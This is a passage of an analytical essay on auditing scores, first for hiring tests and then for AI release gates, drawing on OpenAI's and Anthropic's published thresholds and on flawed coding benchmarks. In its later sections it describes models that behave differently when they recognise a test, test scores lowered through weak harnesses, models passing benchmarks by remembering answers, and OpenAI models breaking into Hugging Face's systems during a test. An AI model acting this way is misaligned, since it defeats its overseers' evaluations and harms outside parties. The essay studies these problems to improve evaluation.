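Group is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. If c and d are both zero, a single line fits both groups. If c is not zero, one group performs better at a score of zero, and at every other score too if d is zero. If d is not zero, performance rises more with each additional point of score in one group than in the other.

Suppose half the call centre's applicants are over 40, and the two age groups have the same distribution of scores. Any cut score will select both groups at the same rate, so the impact ratio is 1. But older agents know more about dealing with upset customers, which the games don't measure. Predicted performance is 0.30 × score for younger applicants and 0.30 × score + 0.40 for older ones. A cut score of zero would therefore accept a younger applicant who scores 0.1 and has a predicted performance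 of 0.03, but reject an older applicant who scores −0.1 and has a predicted performance of 0.37. A single line fitted to everyone would overpredict performance by 0.20 for younger applicants and underpredict it by 0.20 for older ones.

Now suppose the games measure something useful in younger applicants, but only familiarity with phones in older ones. The slope would be 0.30 in the younger group and zero in the older one, so d would be −0.30. Selection rates would still be equal, but the top tenth of younger applicants would perform 0.53 standard deviations better than the average younger applicant, while the top tenth of older applicants would perform no better than the average older applicant.

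Differences in slope are hard to detect. If the correlation is 0.30 in one group and 0.15 in the other, the auditor needs about 630 people from each group to detect the difference, as in the earlier comparison of hiring periods. A study of 50 recruits that finds no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that a score works equally well for everyone.

Noise in test scores can also create a false group difference. Suppose two groups differ in true skill by half a standard deviation, and the test measures that skill with a reliability of 0.80. When two people from different groups get the same score, the one from the lower-scoring group is more likely to have been lucky, and on average has 0.10 standard deviations less skill. The regression will then show a small group difference even though the test measures the same skill equally well in both groups.

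The test's most serious weakness is that it assumes the criterion, here the supervisors' ratings, is unbiased. Suppose older agents actually serve callers 0.40 standard deviations better than younger agents with the same score, but supervisors mark them down by the same amount because they assume older people are slow. The regression finds c = 0, and the score passes. If instead the two groups served callers equally well at the same score, the same biased ratings would make the model appear to favour older applicants. More data won't help, because new ratings would have the same bias. The centre needs another measure, such as the share of callers who ring back, or ratings by people who hear recordings with the agents' voices disguised.

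This limits what we can conclude from earlier research. The committee that warned about coaching for the General Aptitude Test Battery also found that a single prediction line was not biased against Black applicants and, if anything, tended to predict too high a rating for them. That finding is good evidence about supervisors' ratings, but it is evidence about how well people did the job only to the extent that the supervisors were fair.

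### When US law calls for an audit

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to practices that look neutral but disproportionately exclude one group. The employer had required a high school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call the effect of such practices disparate impact, and Congress wrote liability for it into Title VII in 1991.

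A disparate-impact case has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 set out how employers could meet the second step. They treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, but require no validity study if there is no adverse impact. A vendor whose model passes the four-fifths rule may therefore avoid having to show that its score predicts anything, which gives it a strong reason to concentrate on passing the rule.

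On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion to the federal regulator of employment discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. In July, the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis (OPM, 2026).

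On 16 October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, which applies to private employers. The National Law Review (2026) reports that these parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact and validating tests. The EEOC had projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. As of 4 December, no news outlet had reported that the EEOC had published the rule, so the guidelines were apparently still in force.

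If the guidelines were withdrawn, the disparate-impact provision in Title VII would still apply. Applicants could still sue employers over a test, but employers would no longer have federal instructions for defending it. The EEOC itself is likely to stay out of such cases. After the agency withdrew its guidance on criminal records on 28 October, National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicted that the agency would keep declining to pursue disparate-impact complaints and would issue letters allowing the applicants to sue on their own.

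Some states are moving the other way. The National Law Review reports that 14 state attorneys general have issued joint guidance affirming that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules cover automated hiring tools. Illinois prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and will extend disparate-impact liability to employment more broadly from June 2027.

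Auditors may find it harder to get the data they need. The EEOC has a separate, earlier-stage proposal to end the guidelines' record-keeping duties, which include keeping validation documents and data that allow comparisons by race, sex and ethnicity. It also wants to abolish the EEO-1, an annual report in which larger employers count their workers by job category, race and sex, and sent the final rule for review on 9 November, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). EEO-1 reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a hiring model's impact ratio. Losing the applicant records would harm audits more, since missing race data already prevented Bommasani and colleagues from testing more than half of the pymetrics positions for Black applicants.

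### The dispute over disparate impact

The main argument against the current rules is about incentives. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost any hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit will adjust its practices to get the right racial numbers. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. In the Office's view, even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

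The Office also objects to the cost of validation. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It argues that these requirements discourage new hiring methods and push employers towards racial balancing as a cheaper way to avoid legal trouble.

The opinion would replace the guidelines with a presumption that tests are job-related. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. Disparate impact would then serve only to uncover probable intentional discrimination. The Justice Department says that employers could use aptitude tests and SAT scores without fear that different results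 between groups would, on their own, violate Title VII.

Defenders of disparate impact argue that a practice can shut people out for no good reason even if nobody intends it. *Griggs* is the standard example, since the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, opposed the agency's retreat and pointed to the "inherent biases" that AI hiring tools can contain. According to Seyfarth, another law firm, she later defended collecting demographic data to detect disparate impact in a debate on workforce reports. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas replied by citing the Justice Department's opinion.

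The opinion does not bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still lose a disparate-impact case but should expect defendants to use the opinion's arguments. Some employers are now struggling to decide whether to keep the data that would reveal a disparity. One lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* finds it ironic that the EEOC wants to end the reporting of race and sex data, because the data can help employers defend themselves as well as applicants sue.

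The Office's point about incentives is sound but limited. Raghavan and Kim, who don't share its conclusion, also describe developers who adjust models until the ratio looks safe. But the proposed presumption is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. It is also a poor fit for learned models. Someone can look at a typing test for typists and see why it should work, whereas a model may use thousands of signals that nobody chose. Humantic AI's personality scores were plausible enough to sell, but they changed greatly when a student's résumé contained a LinkedIn link.

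If validation is too burdensome, regulators could shorten the list of essential items. They could also ask for basic evidence of validity regardless of the impact ratio, as Tippins recommends on professional grounds. Vendors would then gain less from focusing on the ratio, because an acceptable ratio would no longer excuse them from showing that the score is valid.

### New York City's Local Law 144

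New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first US law to specifically require bias audits of hiring algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions on hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

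The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require evidence that scores predict performance. Using the median can mislead too, because an employer that hires the top tenth may have a much lower ratio at that cutoff than the one it publishes.

Pooling data across employers is another weakness. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that its worked example appears to combine all of it. A vendor with the pymetrics results could then publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning the 82 positions. The researchers recommend that auditors report results for each position.

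For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers' websites, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool doesn't substantially assist a human decision. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing report or notice breaks the law, so the researchers called the pattern "null compliance".

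New York State's comptroller found a similar problem with enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants can't easily complain about a tool they may not know exists.

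### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more than a ratio. It classifies AI systems for recruiting, selecting and evaluating workers as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act gives the main duties to the provider, usually the vendor. The provider must manage risks, examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document the system, and state how accurate it is and by what measure. Employers must use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell workers and applicants that it is in use. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. For hiring systems, the provider can generally assess its own compliance instead of hiring an outside auditor.

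These duties cover more of what an auditor needs than Local Law 144 does, but how much they help depends on what "accurate" means. A provider that trains its model on recruiters' past choices could report how accurately the model reproduces those choices, which is not evidence about job performance. Collecting data on race is also more legally sensitive in the EU than in the US, so some providers may have trouble making the comparisons that would reveal bias.

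### What the Workday and Eightfold suits could disclose

Lawsuits can force a vendor to hand over records that no audit law requires it to publish. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a California federal court in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. He says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 the judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software, so Workday itself could be liable. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on a preliminary basis as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday denies the claims and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

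The age claim depends on a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded disparate impact under that law from its opinion, so the change in the federal position affects the case less directly.

The plaintiffs could use discovery to seek scores or recommendations by age group, the cut scores employers chose, and any validity studies. With those records, an expert could calculate impact ratios for each employer and position, and perhaps test for differential prediction where employers kept performance data. But courts often let companies keep these records confidential, and a settlement could end the case before any of them became public.

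Two job seekers sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in a California state court in January 2026. They allege that it compiles information about applicants and scores their likely fit for a job, and that this makes its reports "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the court agrees, employers would have to tell applicants about the reports and give them a copy before rejecting them because of one, and applicants could dispute errors. Eightfold denies wrongdoing and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

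An applicant who could see her file might discover that the software had attached somebody else's profile to her name, as Humantic AI once did with a student's reference. But one file can't show whether the vendor's scores favour a group. A researcher who collected many files from volunteers would still need to know how the other applicants scored and how the people hired performed in the job.

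## How a capability score decides whether an AI model is released

An employer usually compares many applicants on one score, whereas the developer of a new AI model has many test scores for one model and must decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. A rule that makes this decision depend on test results is called a deployment gate. Two American developers have published theirs: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic, which makes Claude, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

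### From a feared ability to a decision

To set a release gate, a developer first picks an ability that it either fears or requires. OpenAI, for example, fears that a model could help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical weapon. The company tracks an ability most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

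The developer then chooses test tasks. It can't let people build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so it uses substitutes, such as questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. OpenAI says its automated tests measure proxies. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the level of capability OpenAI is worried about.

The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. The score alone doesn't settle the question, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

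A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

Anthropic leaves more to judgement. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed often. It now relies on a written argument about the risk, and its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The policy still includes some numbers. A model crosses one threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its expected rate and automated research is a plausible cause. Even with these numbers, deciding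 whether a model has crossed the threshold is imprecise. Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out an earlier AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

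On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

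Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. A perfect score can't show how far an ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

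OpenAI's announcement gives no test score that would count as Critical. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but the expert assessments in the announcement concern one browser and one operating system. Somebody had to judge that success on those two would extend to other systems. This inference is reasonable, but a different committee could have asked for more targets first.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. While the question of whether Astra was Critical was open, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. The pause also followed an incident in which other OpenAI models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI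 announced the Critical finding, it also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The finding therefore delayed the release and limited who could use those abilities, but did not prevent the release.

Test scores also helped to justify the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. So refusals alone would be weak protection, and OpenAI adds software that monitors what users ask and what the model does.

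### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not its CB-2 threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists.

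The CB-1 finding had become routine by then. Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July, and its account of Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes releasing that model with the protections already used for Opus 5. Treating a model as CB-1 means applying the protections without first proving that the model has the ability. These protections include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) and controls on who may bypass them. Once a developer has built them, it can apply them to the next model with little extra work, so the exact score at CB-1 matters less.

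The CB-2 finding depends more on judgement, because the policy sets no score for replacing a specialist. An obvious test would compare what expert teams achieve with and without the model, but few people are qualified to take part. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same finding for another Anthropic model, points out that the finding depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Anthropic described the finding for an earlier version, Mythos 5, as much less clear than for previous models. It believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help. A model can give such help and still fall below the threshold because it does not replace the specialist.

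Anthropic revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to reflect the danger more accurately. An auditor should ask whether any recent model would have crossed the threshold under the old wording but not under the new one, just as an auditor of a hiring test would ask why the pass mark had changed between two groups of applicants.

If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic commits to applying protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advising policymakers on detecting the threats. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry at this level but doesn't promise to follow that recommendation alone. By contrast, its first policy included a commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Frankel and Kartik's argument about manipulable scores implies that lower stakes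 should make Anthropic's test results more trustworthy, because the company has less to lose from a high score. But the results also have less effect on what the company does.

### Hiring and release compared

| | Hiring | Release under a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Applicants | A model the developer built |
| Who runs the test | The employer or its vendor | Mainly the developer |
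| Which score helps the party under test | A high one | A low one |
| How many candidates | Often hundreds | One, or a few versions |
| Which error is worse | Depends on the job | Missing a dangerous ability |
| Who sees the outcome | The employer, for people it hired | The developer in part, for use of its own service |

An error in a score matters more when there are fewer candidates. If the call centre's scores are slightly too high for some applicants and too low for others, some of the errors will cancel out across 50 recruits. A developer that underestimates one model's capability has no other scores to offset the error.

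A developer that adds safeguards to a model never sees what people would have done with it if the safeguards weren't there, just as an employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A year without a disaster could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model was never dangerous.

The developer also has a conflict of interest that an employer does not. The call centre wants to know if an applicant is less capable than she seems, because it will have to pay her if it hires her. An AI developer builds the model, usually tests it, and earns money from releasing it. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk report only when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, although a trust that helps govern the company can request a review at other times. OpenAI works with outside evaluators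 when it considers this warranted and feasible.

### When a low score is worth money

Applicants practise for tests, so an auditor of a hiring model worries that scores are too high. When an AI model's score is compared with a danger threshold, the concern is that it is too low, because a high score is expensive for the developer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security requirements at OpenAI caused significant costs and research delays, and monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

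A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything. It can test a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, give the model poor tools, or stop testing once the result is reassuring. A team that is just short of time may do the same. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered a substantial underestimate of the model's abilities unlikely.

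To avoid underestimating what a model can do, OpenAI says it tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available harness (the software around the model during a test). It treats even that result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. Employers rarely need to do this, because applicants already have a reason to do their best. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

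Suppose a developer tests a model with ten harnesses, and the scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest will be about 42 on average and the highest about 58. The highest is more relevant because an attacker can choose the harness that works best, though part of that score may be luck. An auditor of a danger test should therefore check whether the developer reported only the lowest score, rather than only the highest, as an auditor of a hiring model would.

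Developers also have reasons to report a high score. Companies that defend computer networks want a model that is good at finding flaws, so a high cybersecurity score also helps sell the model. A developer that hides a danger may later face lawsuits and lose trust. In Astra's case, OpenAI announced a finding that brought the company extra costs and restrictions. This is some evidence that a developer will accept an unwelcome result, though OpenAI made the announcement soon after a public security incident and still planned to release the model.

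When a score is used to show that a model is fit for a task, the incentive is the same as in hiring. If the call centre considered using an AI agent to answer its phones, the agent's vendor would want a high score and might train the agent on questions like those in the test. The same incentive applies to measures of safeguards, such as Astra's refusal rate. A single release decision can therefore depend on some scores that the developer wants to be low and others that it wants to be high, and the auditor needs to look for different errors in each.

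### How licensing boards set a pass mark

The developer's choice of threshold matters as much as the score. Licensing boards often set pass marks with a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, each panellist estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. Each panellist's estimates are then added up, and the pass mark is the average of these totals.

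Suppose an electricians' exam has three questions, and the panel's average estimates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The just-competent candidate would get 2.1 of them right on average. If the estimates on a full exam of 100 questions averaged 0.68, the pass mark would be 68. Some boards then lower it slightly so that fewer competent candidates fail because of measurement error.

The method relies on judgement, so another panel might arrive at 65 or 72. But the board records the panel's judgement on each question, so others can examine it. It also helps that the panellists have worked with electricians who were only just competent.

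Employers have more freedom. The Uniform Guidelines say that cut scores should be reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable work. An employer that fills its vacancies from the top of the list doesn't set a standard. At the call centre, for example, the cut score is whatever the 50th-ranked applicant scored.

### A cut score when one error is far worse

Another way to set a cut score starts from the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, M the expected cost of releasing such a model without safeguards, and A the cost of restricting a harmless model. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means

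p > A / (A + M)

Suppose the harm would cost $200 billion, and a dangerous model released without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing it. M, the expected cost of releasing such a model, is then $2 billion. If restricting a safe model costs $20 million, the developer should restrict any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. For simplicity, this assumes that the restrictions always work.

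To turn that chance into a cut score, the developer needs to know how scores relate to the ability. Suppose 10% of the models it tests are dangerous. The dangerous models' scores average 70 and the harmless models' scores average 40, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 62 then has about an even chance of being dangerous, and one that scores 47 has about a 1% chance. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 models.

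| Restrict models that score at least | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 21 | 13 | $42.6 billion |
| 47 | 1 | 218 | $6.5 billion |

The lower cut restricts nearly a quarter of the harmless models but is still much cheaper. This result depends on the invented costs. If needless restrictions cost $200 million, the break-even chance rises to 9% and the best cut score rises to about 55.

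### Whether published AI thresholds have such a derivation

Neither company's document derives its thresholds this way. OpenAI states how large a harm must be to count as severe, which is one of the quantities in the calculation, but its framework doesn't estimate how likely the harm is or how much would be lost through a needless delay. The framework also doesn't give the indicative thresholds or explain how OpenAI chooses them, so outsiders can't examine them as they could an Angoff panel's estimates. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, describes the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and the level of assurance required from safeguards against misuse as unclear.

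According to the same critique, misuse is fairly low-stakes when a developer offers a model only through its own online service, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. If so, M is smaller and the cut score can be higher. This argument is weaker for the harms that OpenAI tracks, because OpenAI selects them for being immediate or impossible to remedy. It also doesn't apply to a stolen copy of the model, which the developer can't withdraw.

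A full derivation may not yet be possible. Hardly anyone has studied a model that was only just able to help build a weapon, whereas a licensing board has seen many barely competent electricians, so there are no measured averages to replace the 40 and 70 in the example. Anthropic once required a fixed safety margin so that a test would give warning before further scaling made a model dangerous. It dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be.

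Developers could still publish rough estimates of the costs and the break-even chance, which others could then dispute. Even without exact figures, unequal costs change how much evidence is needed before release. If the break-even chance is about 1%, a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs evidence that the chance of danger is below 1%. Not finding the ability in a test may not be enough. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra before it had established that the model was Critical.

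## Whether AI capability scores are stable and measure what they claim

A cut score is useful only if the scores compared with it don't depend on conditions that should not matter. In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 test was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves.

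### Two harnesses, two scores

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model has to write notes to retain information. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores at four settings for how much the model reasons.

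| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A gap in scores between harnesses counts as unreliability only if the choice of harness shouldn't matter, like the file format of a résumé. But a harness may be more like the customer database that the call centre's agents use every day. If the centre tested them without it, low scores wouldn't show that the test was inconsistent, because the centre would have left out part of their normal working arrangement.

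If users will get the harness, it is part of the system for a release decision, so a developer that sells Astra with its memory features should judge the product by the adapter score. A danger test needs the best available harness, as explained earlier. For both purposes, 62.7% is an underestimate. The gap is evidence of unreliability only when someone uses the score to make a claim about the model regardless of its software, such as that it learns new games as well as people do.

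The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize will now report both results. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* similarly runs every model on a coding test with the same command-line software. A shared harness can still disadvantage a model built to work with other tools.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is large either way, but part of the reported gap came from the harness software.

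An auditor could run 20 models in both harnesses and correlate the results, as Rhea and colleagues did with résumé formats. A high correlation would mean that models rank in a similar order in both harnesses. It would not justify using the same cut score for both, since Astra would pass a cut score of 80% in one harness and fail it in the other.

### Repeated runs and reworded questions

Retesting is much easier with AI than with people. An applicant who retakes a game remembers it and may get tired, but a model starts afresh unless its harness stores something from the last attempt. But many runs can make a result look more precise than it is.

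Suppose a model takes a 100-task test ten times and solves only the same 50 tasks each time, so it always scores 50%. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider field, the model's success rate across that field could still be about 10 percentage points higher or lower.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a milder version of this pattern in records from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. For 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, every run ended the same way. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the AI and the length of the task. When runs on the same task correlate, their value as evidence about the AI's general success rate is

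equivalent independent runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, six runs are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than two. After a few runs per task, a developer should therefore spend its money on more tasks.

Repeating the same question doesn't measure how much its wording matters. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that traditional test theory treats people's errors as random, whereas changes in wording, settings or earlier conversation can shift an AI's results systematically. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly with one prompt and 60% with another, equally reasonable prompt, a thousand runs with the first prompt will still give about 70%.

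Score shifts caused by wording may not cancel out across questions, because the same people usually write all the questions in a similar style. Jo and Wilson suggest testing several wordings of each question and treating the question, rather than each wording, as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Evaluators still have to decide which wordings are natural, since nobody knows the full range users will try.

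### Faulty test questions

A faulty question can give the same wrong result every time. AI developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to measure coding ability. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report or request along with the project's code, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

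OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further review, for which OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct change that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't describe. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

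OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that a capable model often failed, and found flaws in 59.4% of them. That rate shouldn't be applied to the whole set, because tests that reject correct work cause failures and so should be more common among the problems OpenAI chose. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4% of the 500. If the engineers judged correctly, at least that share of the whole set is flawed. The true share could be higher, because some of the 362 unaudited problems may also have flaws, including tests so lax that incorrect changes pass.

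OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, which led to a count of 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the whole set is broken could be too low, because only the flagged tasks received the closer review.

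The faults in SWE-bench Pro could raise or lower scores. The engineers considered lax tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents' review found this in 4.1%. If all 200 tasks in the lower count of broken tasks had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above about 73%. The best models were passing 80.3% by then, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, because the tests were lax or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

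The direction of the error matters for a release decision, because overly strict tests can make a dangerous model look harmless and lax tests can make a poor coding assistant look ready for sale. OpenAI has an interest in finding overly strict tests, since they suggest that its models are better than their scores. But it also reported the lax ones, and others had doubts about SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed it from its coding index in mid-June.

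This kind of audit works better for AI than for people. A test publisher can look for questions that strong applicants get wrong, but it can't ask an applicant to try the same question 64 times. An auditor should also check a random sample of the 362 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's method left out. If 10 of 100 sampled problems were faulty, the estimated number of faulty problems in the full set would rise from 82 to about 118, or 24%.

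### Answers in the training data

Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention, and in its written reasoning the model identified the software version that had introduced it.

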